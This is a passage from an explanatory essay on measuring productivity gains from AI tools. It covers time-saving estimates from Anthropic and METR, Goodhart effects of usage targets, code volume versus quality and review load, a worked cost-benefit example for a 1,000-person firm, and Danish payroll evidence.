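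The estimates of how long tasks would take without AI are also rough. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software jobs for which developers had recorded the actual time. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude did fairly well given that it saw only each job's title and description, but it overestimated short jobs, underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall.

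### Anthropic's revisions

Two months later, Anthropic reworked its 1.8% figure. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) used a million chat conversations and a million records from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. They first reproduced the figure, then relaxed the assumptions behind it.

| Assumption | Extra labour productivity growth, percentage points a year |
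|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Time savings reduced by Claude's failure rate | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Slow tasks hold up the rest of the job | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Slow tasks hold up the rest, and failures count | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Workers can easily shift to the tasks AI speeds up | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, including rarely seen tasks | About 5 |

The adjustment for failures is large because Claude rated its own work as successful in only 67% of the chats and 49% of the API records. The adjustment for slow tasks covers cases such as a teacher who plans lessons faster with AI but still spends the same hours in the classroom. The last row shows how sensitive the method is to the cut-off for rare tasks. Appel and colleagues left out tasks that made up less than 0.02% of conversations, and chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result.

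The chat logs alone can't show which row is closest to the truth, since that depends on how far one kind of work can replace another. The revisions also leave METR's objection unanswered, because they still apply a single speed-up to everything within an O*NET entry. On the other hand, all the figures assume that AI stays as it was in November 2025 for ten years. The models in use now are much more capable, so the estimates may be too low.

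### What seven people's coding transcripts show

Amy Deng of METR applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts that seven METR staff members produced with Claude Code in January 2026. An LLM estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. Deng told it to ignore failed attempts and time spent setting up agents. To measure the time staff spent, she counted the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. Each period counted once, however many agents the person was running.

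Counting only the time a person is active at the computer deals with a problem in METR's second trial, because an agent's background work does not add to the person's hours. But it may miss some working time, such as ten minutes spent reading code without typing.

Dividing one estimate by the other gave time-saving factors from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest factor, 11.6x, ran an average of 2.7 agents at once and used Claude Code for more than 11 hours a day. The person with the lowest, 2.1x, ran barely more than one agent at once and used it for a little over an hour a day. In the most extreme transcript, a user sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, and the LLM estimated that this would have taken a person 13 hours.

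Deng treats these factors as a soft upper bound on the real gain. She had a colleague review eight of their own code changes, and the colleague would not have made three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. They may still have been useful, but the colleague had not thought them worth the effort before. Deng also compared the LLM's time estimates with 34 human estimates. The LLM's estimates tended to be longer and were typically off by a factor of two or three.

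The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. If a researcher codes for four hours at 4x and then spends four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall gain is 2.5x. Deng calls the bound soft because the researcher might gain even more from AI on tasks outside Claude Code, though she doubts this was true of her colleagues.

The research group Epoch AI used a version of Deng's method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It had three LLMs estimate how long each accepted code change by 41 regular contributors would have taken by hand. By these estimates, contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of manual work on 8% of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that figure comes from only about 100 working days. It was about 1% through the second half of 2025,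 so most of the increase came in 2026.

No unaided person can do more than 24 hours' work in a day, so these contributors probably produced much more code with AI. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently. The estimates are also imprecise. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest.

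### Work that was impossible before

The speed gain on old tasks has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out everything people started doing because of AI. Cunningham imagines a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Households gain almost nothing if the gain is measured by what they used to buy, since they spent almost nothing on gold. But if they now spend 1% of their income on things made of gold, everything they buy would cost about twice their income at the old prices, so they appear to be twice as rich. The true gain is somewhere between these two estimates.

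The argument about Cadillac tasks fails for some new tasks. A programmer who never built a personal app chose not to, which suggests it was worth less to them than the time it would have taken, but a landscaper who cannot program never had that choice. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), an analysis of interviews with Claude users, includes a landscaper who was building a music app. The app was worth no more to the landscaper than the price of hiring a programmer, but that price could be thousands of dollars. Another user said they could not afford a social media manager, so Claude's help was worth less to them than a manager's salary, but perhaps not much less.

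Among the interviewed users who mentioned productivity, 48% described doing things they could not do before, and 40% described working faster. A survey that measured only minutes saved would miss much of what these people valued. However, the interviewees were volunteers with personal accounts, and Claude classified their answers. Some of the new work was for a hobby or side business, which matters to the user but not to their employer.

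Chat logs suggest that a smaller share of work could not have been done without AI. Appel and colleagues used Claude to estimate that users could have done 88% of all tasks, and 82% of software tasks, themselves. Anthropic (2026) found that tasks in a later sample, from February 2026, were slightly harder for people to do without AI. For the roughly 12% of tasks that users could not have done themselves, there is no meaningful estimate of the time they would take without AI, so a speed gain that includes a guess at that time means very little.

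Cunningham proposes an experiment that avoids guessing how long a task would take by hand. Researchers would add a small chore before each use of the AI, such as a minute of the puzzles that websites use to detect bots, and see which tasks people gave up. If someone drops a task over one extra minute, it was barely worth the time it took with AI. If people would put up with an hour's delay, the task is worth at least an hour to them, whether or not they could have done it by hand.

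## Counting output when quality and usefulness change

Few companies could add a chore to every use of an LLM to find out what the work was worth. Most count what their systems already log, such as lines of code, support tickets, documents or tokens, the small pieces of text by which vendors measure and bill LLM use. These counts cost almost nothing, cover every employee and don't depend on anyone's memory. But they are a fair guide to value only while the average unit stays worth about the same:

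Value of output = number of units × average worth of a unit

LLMs change both the number of reports a business produces and their average value. A long report used to take days, so people usually wrote one only when they had a good reason. Now that a draft takes minutes, a department can write twice as many. If it does, and the average report is worth half as much, the total value stays the same.

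The size of the gain also depends on which unit a company counts. Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks but merged 98% more code changes into their shared code. The average change was 154% larger, so a count of lines would have shown a gain of roughly 400%. These are a vendor's figures, and teams that take up AI early may be unusual in other ways.

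Lines of code are an especially poor unit because the length of a change has little to do with its difficulty. When Epoch AI asked LLMs to estimate the work behind changes to Codex, it warned them that renaming something across 500 lines is quick, while a 60-line change to subtle logic can take a day.

### When a count becomes a target

Counts become less reliable once people know they are being judged by them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied this problem at a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many more people tried the assistant, but query counts bunched at 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

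The company later lowered the target to 100, and its branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them. The number of queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. For every 100 queries under the old target, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related queries | 69 | 66 |
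| Repeated or off-task queries | 31 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The small fall in work-related queries could be due to chance. Under the old target, the total overstated real use by almost half, and a manager watching only the total would have mistaken the change for a serious drop in adoption. Sales staff sold 7% more per month under the lower target, perhaps because they wasted less time on filler.

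Several technology companies counted tokens instead. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked staff on a dashboard by their activity on its AI coding platform, and that some employees had agents do pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told employees that the ranking would not affect their performance reviews, but *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that some feared managers were watching it anyway. A metric can therefore distort behaviour even when it is not an official target. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reports that the consulting firm Accenture explicitly told senior managers they must use its AI tools consistently to be considered for top promotions.

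Tokens are also an input, so they belong with the costs in any productivity ratio. A company that rewards staff for using them is rewarding spending. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month.

Counting usage has some merit early on. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, argues that a leaderboard can get hesitant developers to try the tools, although trying them doesn't guarantee results. Amazon scrapped its ranking but still defends usage counts. In an October 2026 memo it called them "deeply flawed", but said they had correlated well with the results it cares about. That correlation is weak evidence that AI caused the results, because productive engineers may use more of everything. The memo gives sounder practical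 advice when it tells managers to ask why the teams that use AI least are not benefiting, and whether the teams that use it most are delivering more.

### Anthropic's eightfold increase in code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so using another of those years as the baseline would hardly change the result. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to inflate the number. It also says the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

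Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's whole job. Kwa's simplest model is the square-root rule from METR's example of the software engineer, with code and all other work as the two kinds of output. It assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, that a line is worth as much as it used to be, and that AI does not help with the other half of the job:

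Gain = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

The exponent is the share of time spent on code. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median answer from people he asked. The gain would be 1.9 with a share of 30% and 4.3 with a share of 70%.

How easily code can replace other research work matters much less in Kwa's estimate, although Cunningham's estimates for a fivefold speed-up ranged from about 9% to 40% depending on the same assumption. Cunningham started from how much faster people work, while Kwa starts from how much code they produced, which already reflects how they rearranged their time. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so they would have had to write code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If code replaces other work easily, they would have spent most of the day coding and needed a much smaller speed-up.

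| Can code replace other work? | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| Enough to keep its share of time constant | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

This stability is partly luck, because the effect of the assumption cancels out almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4 times. The true increase in useful code may be well below that.

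AI may write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' finished changes were about 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in code per person by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, and the square root of 4.4 is 2.1. Kwa also tried a model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, which gives a range of 2.3 to 2.7 before the adjustment for length and 1.8 to 2.1 after it. Kwa doubts that length explains much more than this. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Newer models do not seem much wordier than those of late 2025. But Kwa says code could bloat further if researchers no longer have time to read it.

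Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa estimates that such code is worth at least 4% as much as code people would write by hand, because AI rarely makes writing it more than 25 times faster and people presumably think it is worth the time it still takes. But people do not always spend their time sensibly, and a researcher who enjoys writing code with AI may write more of it than the research needs.

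Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush accepts that a twofold gain for a single researcher is plausible, but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. By the square-root rule, that is about a 1.6-fold gain.

Kwa's own central estimate, which counts only help with code, is about 2.5. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.83. Even then, Anthropic's research would not advance three times as fast, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' productivity would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

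### Speed and quality in software

Kwa had to borrow a figure for wordiness from an old trial because a line count does not measure quality. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured both speed and quality, comparing 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months, the gain had disappeared.

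The code problems lasted longer than the initial speed gain. Warnings from automated checking tools rose by 30%, and code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Most of that increase came from the projects getting bigger, since more code produces more warnings. Once the researchers allowed for size, the effect on warnings disappeared and complexity was about 9% higher. Their model suggests that complex code slows later work, but complexity would have had to triple to cancel Cursor's initial boost. Many developers had probably stopped using Cursor, because the projects that kept updating their Cursor settings also kept some of the speed.

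A study with newer tools found a lasting gain. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

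| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that got a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Developers do not seem to have gamed the target. They could have split their work into smaller changes, but the changes got larger. Output rose very little when the company announced the target and more when each developer started using AI. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1. They cannot be more precise because much of the increase reached everyone in the same months, including people who did not use the tools. They also regard the company as close to a best case, since it placed no limit on AI spending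 and had many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

Merged changes are harder to inflate than queries because a colleague normally has to approve each one. At this company, the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Reviewers responded mostly by approving more changes without comment. The company counted twice as many merged changes per developer, but each merge was somewhat weaker evidence that a colleague had checked the change carefully.

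The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence against slow damage, because developers rarely undo a change just because it is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. Both kinds of fix count as output, so a programmer who merges a faulty change and then repairs it is credited with two changes instead of one.

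The extra output also cost more to produce. Monthly spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per change rose more than tenfold. This spending is still small compared with an engineer's salary, but a count of merged changes leaves it out.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports the same strain on reviewers at a large multinational company. Developers there said AI had added to the burden of review because changes were larger, more numerous and sometimes poor, and because some developers took too little responsibility for the code they submitted. In the Faros AI data, review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%, and companies showed no measurable improvement in how often or how reliably they released software.

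How much the loss of human review matters depends on how well AI can review code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of human review at lower cost, though it collects no new data. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from human reviewers and only 16.6% of those from AI agents. Agents may make many more suggestions, including trivial ones, so the low rate does not prove that they miss serious faults. If AI review works well, the company with the doubled target lost little by cutting back on human review. Otherwise, its developers will later work more slowly on code that no person has read closely.

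### Office documents that someone else has to check

A programmer's change at least passes through a system that logs who reviewed it. A weak report or slide deck usually goes straight to colleagues, and nobody logs the time they spend working out what it means:

Net time saved = time the author saves − extra time recipients spend

In the Department for Business and Trade's small test, Copilot saved officials about seven minutes on a set of slides but made the slides much less accurate. If five colleagues each lose two minutes to a wrong number on one of those slides, the ten minutes lost are more than Copilot saved.

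The brand task from the BCG experiment is better evidence, because hundreds of consultants did it. Those with GPT-4 worked faster but chose the wrong brand more often, so the gain per hour depends on what the firm counts:

| What the firm counts | Change with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Recommendations per hour | 23% more |
| Correct recommendations per hour | 4% more |
| Wrong recommendations per hour | 2.2 times as many |

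The task was designed to mislead GPT-4, so these rates don't describe ordinary office work, but the same arithmetic applies wherever a tool makes people faster and less accurate. Such errors also take time to find. The recommendations written with GPT-4 read better than the others, so a manager could not spot careless thinking by looking for clumsy writing. If the manager spends ten more minutes checking each recommendation, the firm loses more time than the seven minutes the consultant saved.

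Activity counts can include the extra work that a poor document creates, which makes output appear to rise. A colleague who receives a muddled report may send two emails asking what it means, hold a meeting about it and write a corrected version. A system that counts documents, emails and meetings would then log more work for both the colleague and the report's author.

Good documents can also become a burden if there are too many, because someone has to read even the proposals that are rejected. Anthropic says that its staff, working with highly capable models, now produce far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue.

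Each month, a company could take a random sample of documents and ask the recipients, rather than the writers, how long they spent reading and correcting each one and whether they used it. To compare documents written with and without AI, the company would also need to know which ones were written with AI, but the recipients should not know this when they answer.

### Improvements that counts miss

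Counting output can also make AI look less useful than it is. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, professionals with ChatGPT wrote faster and better. A firm that counted documents per hour would have seen a gain of about two-thirds and missed the improvement in quality.

Better work can lower a count of output. Suppose a support team receives 750 new problems a week, at six minutes each, and 250 follow-up messages, at three minutes each, from customers whose first answer did not help. An AI assistant then improves the first answers, and follow-ups fall to 50 a week.

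| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 1,000 | 800 |
| Hours worked | 87.5 | 77.5 |
| Tickets closed per hour | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| New problems dealt with | 750 | 750 |

Tickets per hour fall by 10% because 200 fewer customers have to write in twice, even though the team handles the same problems in 11% less time. The company would see the gain if it counted problems solved for good instead of tickets closed.

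In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 software fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. In a count of merged changes, these would be equal to 800 spelling corrections. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so four years of salary overstates its value. Its value depends on how much trouble the errors had been causing customers.

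Anthropic also found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. This was a retrospective test by the company that sells the reviewer. If the result holds up in daily use, much of the benefit will be outages that never happen, which won't appear in any log of completed work. Preventing outages may raise revenue by keeping customers who would have left, but many other things affect revenue too.

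## From saved hours to a company's accounts

A company's accounts show what customers paid and what the company spent. When an LLM saves an employee an hour, neither figure changes by itself, because the salary is the same whether the employee spends the hour serving customers or taking a break.

Change in profit = change in sales − change in costs

A saved hour raises profit only if the company sells more, charges more, or pays for less labour or fewer bought-in services than it otherwise would have.

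### Where a saved hour goes

Suppose an LLM cuts the time an insurer's staff take to write a quote for a business customer from two hours to one. They can use the spare hour to write another quote, which may win a sale, but only if the insurer has requests it would otherwise turn away.

The writer can also spend the hour improving the quote, for example by reading the customer's past claims more carefully. The insurer then misprices fewer policies, which may raise its profit years later, when the claims come in. Or the writer can work at an easier pace, which benefits the writer and may keep a good employee from leaving, but for now the insurer's sales and spending stay the same.

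A saved hour can also produce work that waits at the next step, as when a support team sends refund requests faster than the finance office can process them. If a busy senior underwriter has to approve every quote, the insurer gains only if some of the people who write quotes start helping with approvals.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked Danish workers in late 2024 what they did with the time that AI chatbots saved them. Of those who had saved time, 85% said they spent it on other job tasks, 29% on more of the same tasks, 7% on more breaks and 6% on more leisure (people could give more than one answer). The survey probably understates breaks and leisure, since few people like to report them. "Other job tasks" could also mean anything from a sales call to a meeting that didn't need them. Davenport (2026), in *Ten Reasons Why We Won’t See Productivity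 Improvements from GenAI*, similarly suggests that some of the saved time may go to leisure, such as streaming a World Cup match.

Programming offers the clearest evidence of work piling up at the next step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happened as developers moved from autocomplete to chat-style tools and then to agents that work alone. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a review that reports these figures for the agent stage:

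| What developers produced | Increase over working without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the work that people still do between writing code and publishing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all, and a value well above 1 would mean that they were easy to swap. For a rough idea of what 0.25 implies, suppose that code and human work count equally towards a release. The standard formula is then:

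Releases = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If developers produce 2.8 times as much code and do the same amount of human work, releases rise by 24%. With ten times as much code, releases rise by 26%, and more code than that adds almost nothing. But if developers put 10% more work into testing and launching, 2.8 times the code gives 36% more releases. A manager who wants more finished software should therefore move some of the saved hours to the step where work is waiting.

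Some of the drop from 180% to 30% may come from changes in what a commit or a release contains. Agents may save their work more often than people do, which would make each commit smaller, and a release may contain more than it used to. However, Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage, and an app earns nothing if nobody uses it. This evidence doesn't cover the many programs that companies write for themselves, which never appear in an app store.

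The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (October 2026) describes how gains shrink in the same way from task to job, from team to organisation, and from organisation to economy. The British technology company Bytes commissioned the research. The institute advises redesigning whole processes instead of adding AI to single tasks. For the insurer, that would mean changing how it approves quotes as well as how it writes them.

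### A firm of 1,000 people

Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees surveys its staff and announces that its LLM tools save each person five hours a week. An hour of work costs the firm $60 on average, including benefits, and employees work 46 weeks a year.

1,000 × 5 × 46 × $60 = $13.8m a year

That is 230,000 hours, or the working time of 125 full-time staff. If the claim were true and the saved hours were all spare, the firm could have done the same work with 875 people. Davenport observes that companies hardly ever cut staff based on such estimates, because most don't trust the measurements enough.

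The firm then checks each part of the claim. Its login records show that only 600 people use the tools regularly. It times a random sample of tasks with and without the tools, including the minutes spent on prompts and corrections, and finds that regular users save two hours a week. Managers look at how a sample of users spent the saved time and judge that half of it went into work that somebody wanted.

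| Step | Hours a week that count | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 1,000 people × 5 hours | $13.8m |
| Only regular users | 600 × 5 | $8.28m |
| Measured savings | 600 × 2 | $3.31m |
| Only time put to valued use | 600 × 1 | $1.66m |
| After $0.86m for licences, usage charges and training | | $0.80m |

The tools still look like a good purchase. The return on investment is about 93%, although the original claim implied about 1,500%.

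Even the $0.80m may not appear as profit, because $60 is what an hour costs the firm, not what the firm earns from it. The valued time adds up to 27,600 hours a year, or 15 full-time jobs. The firm saves $1.66m if it avoids 15 hires it would otherwise have made. That takes some reorganising, because the time is spread across 600 people at one hour a week each. The firm could instead use the time to sell more, but it would need to earn an extra $1.66m after other costs to gain as much. If it does neither, its accounts will show only the $0.86m of spending, even if the tools improved the quality of its work.

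A gain of $0.80m would also be too small to confirm from the accounts. If the firm has sales of $200m that rise or fall by about 3% in an ordinary year, a gain of 0.4% of sales would be hidden by the usual variation. The claimed $13.8m is nearly 7% of sales, so the finance department should be able to find it if it exists.

Several of the assumptions may be too cautious:

- The calculation counts nothing for the 400 people who use the tools occasionally or not at all. If they save half an hour a week on average and put half of that to good use, the gain rises by $0.28m.
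- Managers could raise the share of time that goes into valued work. At 80% instead of half, the firm would gain $1.79m after costs.
- Most of the training happens once. If it costs $0.24m this year and nothing next year, next year's gain is $1.04m.
- Some hours are worth far more than $60. Suppose 50 of the users are engineers whose shortage of time limits what the firm can sell, and each extra hour of theirs brings in $300 after other costs. That adds $0.55m.

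The calculation also leaves out improvements in the quality of work, and work that nobody could have done before. The timed sample may miss the tasks that AI helps with most, as METR's second trial probably did. But if regular users save one hour a week instead of two, the firm loses about $32,000. The result depends most on the hours saved and the share of them put to use, so a firm that guesses both learns little from the calculation.

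### What the tools cost

The $0.86m consists of three items:

| Item | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 1,000 people × $30 a month | $0.36m |
| Usage charges | Agents and company software that call an LLM | $0.26m |
| Training | 1,000 people × 4 hours × $60 | $0.24m |

Vendors charge for each licence, whether or not anyone uses it. Half an hour of time valued at $60 an hour covers the $30 monthly fee. But this firm bought 1,000 licences and has 600 regular users, so it pays $50 a month per regular user. Cancelling unused licences would save up to $144,000 a year.

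With usage charges, by contrast, the firm pays by the token, so the heaviest users cost the most. For example, a task might take an employee 40 minutes by hand, at a cost of $40. An agent can attempt it for $4 in usage charges, plus 10 minutes ($10) of the employee's time to instruct the agent and check the result. If the attempt fails, the employee discards it and does the task by hand.

Saving per task = success rate × $40 − $4 − $10

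The firm saves $22 per task if the agent succeeds 90% of the time and $6 if it succeeds 50% of the time, but loses money if the rate is below 35%. The employee's checking costs more than the tokens, so a cheaper model that fails slightly more often can easily cost more overall. The formula also assumes that the employee notices every failure. A mistake that reaches a customer could cost much more than $40.

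The price of doing a given task with a model tends to fall as newer models appear, but a company's total bill can still rise. If the price per token falls by 80% in a year and staff start giving agents jobs that need 20 times as many tokens, the bill becomes four times as large (0.2 × 20). At the software company that doubled its developers' merged changes, spending per developer on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months. Whether a rising bill is a problem depends on what the extra jobs were worth. Davenport calls comparing token costs with labour savings a measurement hassle that hardly anyone undertakes. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that one participant at a dinner for human resources executives had inherited a $10m AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it.

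The cost of integration is harder to estimate. Companies have to connect the tools to their data, decide what staff may type into them, and keep them working after updates. In the Danish survey, 8% of chatbot users whose employers did not promote the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% where employers did. Humlum and Vestergaard classified about 26% of the new tasks that involved AI as integration work, such as writing rules for AI use, and 35% as checking output or making sure it met legal and ethical standards. The remaining tasks, about 42%, produced new content or ideas (the shares are rounded).

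Chatbots also create extra work for some people who don't use them. Among Danish workers who had never used a chatbot, about 4% reported extra work because of chatbots. Among the teachers in this group, the share was 10%, mostly because they had to deal with pupils' use of AI. Surveys that cover only users' time savings leave this work out.

Companies typically spend much less than the invented firm. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives in the United States, most of them chief financial officers, near the end of 2025. Median expected spending on AI in 2026 was $258 per employee at large companies (500 or more employees) and $357 at smaller ones. At $258 per employee, the invented firm, with its 1,000 employees, would pay $0.26m and gain $1.40m, if its staff got as much out of the cheaper tools.

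Most of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training, which made up 54% of AI spending at large companies and 65% at smaller ones. A company spreads the cost of a machine over the years it expects to use it, but a subscription reduces profit in the year the company pays for it. If staff need a year or two to learn to use the tools well, the company's accounts look worse before they look better. Economists call a dip of this kind, measured across firms or whole economies, the productivity J-curve.

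John Graham, one of the economists who ran the survey, therefore advises companies against dividing this year's extra revenue by this year's AI spending. In Estrada (2026), *CFOs believe AI is paying off. Researchers aren’t so sure—yet*, he suggests estimating the value over at least three or four years, and being much more cautious about a project that still shows no return by then. A longer period allows for benefits that take time to appear, but it also gives an optimistic manager more years of benefits to overestimate.

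### Pay and hours in Danish records

If saved hours lower labour costs or raise pay, the change should show up in payroll records. Denmark is a good place to check this because its statistics office can link a person's survey answers to monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 people to take part, from 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to help, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the main survey in late 2024.

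Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average, or 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. The figure was 6.1% for marketing staff and 0.7% for teachers. Respondents chose a range for the time they saved on days when they used a chatbot, and the researchers adjusted for how often they used one. For example, the researchers counted "more than an hour" as 90 minutes, so someone who gave that answer but used a chatbot only once a week saved an average of 18 minutes a day, or 3.75%. Without the adjustment, the figure would have been almost 19%.

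A comparison group alone isn't enough to measure the effect of chatbots on earnings. In the payroll records, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups of users had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's earnings changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found no difference between the changes. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% on earnings or on recorded hours.

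The result was the same for daily users, for people who said they saved over an hour on days they used chatbots, and for employers that combined encouragement with training and their own chatbot. Total hours worked were about the same at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at others, and these workplaces did not cut back noticeably more on young staff. Estimates for single occupations are less precise, but none shows a clear effect. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects above 1%, so articles that quote that number are out of date.

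With a 2% limit, the researchers would have seen the effect if employers had turned a 3% time saving into 3% fewer paid hours, or if workers had received all of it as higher pay. They could have missed a smaller effect, such as workers receiving a third of the gain as higher pay.

Employers may still have gained despite these findings. If people work the same hours for the same pay and produce 3% more, the benefit goes to the company or its customers and doesn't appear in payroll records. Humlum and Vestergaard had companies' financial data only up to 2022, so they could not examine later sales or profit. Recorded hours also don't reveal slack, since an employee who finishes early and reads the news all afternoon still has a full day on record.

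Humlum and Vestergaard think that workplaces absorbed the gains by reorganising work, and note that people who reported larger savings were also more likely to have taken on new tasks. Another explanation is that workers overestimated their savings, as the developers in METR's study did. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this explains everything, because 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not changed their pay. But users can know that their pay hasn't changed and still overestimate the time they saved.

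The one clear change was that chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, especially IT support and office work. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the amount they worked in their current occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. Earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of Danish workers overall. But most Danish workers did not switch, and people often change jobs for better pay, with or without AI. Chatbots may have helped the switchers do unfamiliar jobs, or they may have turned to chatbots because the jobs were new to them.

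The records end in December 2024, when most users had a chat assistant and hardly anyone had an agent. The comparison also can't detect an effect that reached users and non-users alike, although Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers were small, since users' pay and hours did not change. Their study is strong evidence that two years of chatbots barely affected pay and hours in these jobs, but it offers little evidence about the effects of the tools of 2026.

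### What executives report

Executives see sales and costs that employees don't. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Three of the four surveys are run by central banks, which recruit executives for regular panels and don't pay them, so respondents are unlikely to be impostors. Although 69% of the companies used AI, 89% of the executives said it had had no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%, and they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

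These averages depend on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. Executives chose between no effect, a small one (under 5%) and a large one (over 5%), in either direction. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. For the next three years, 25% of executives expected a small gain, 12% a large gain and 60% no effect. The remaining 3% or so expected a loss, which is counted as small here:

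0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5% − 0.03 × 2.5% ≈ 1.45%

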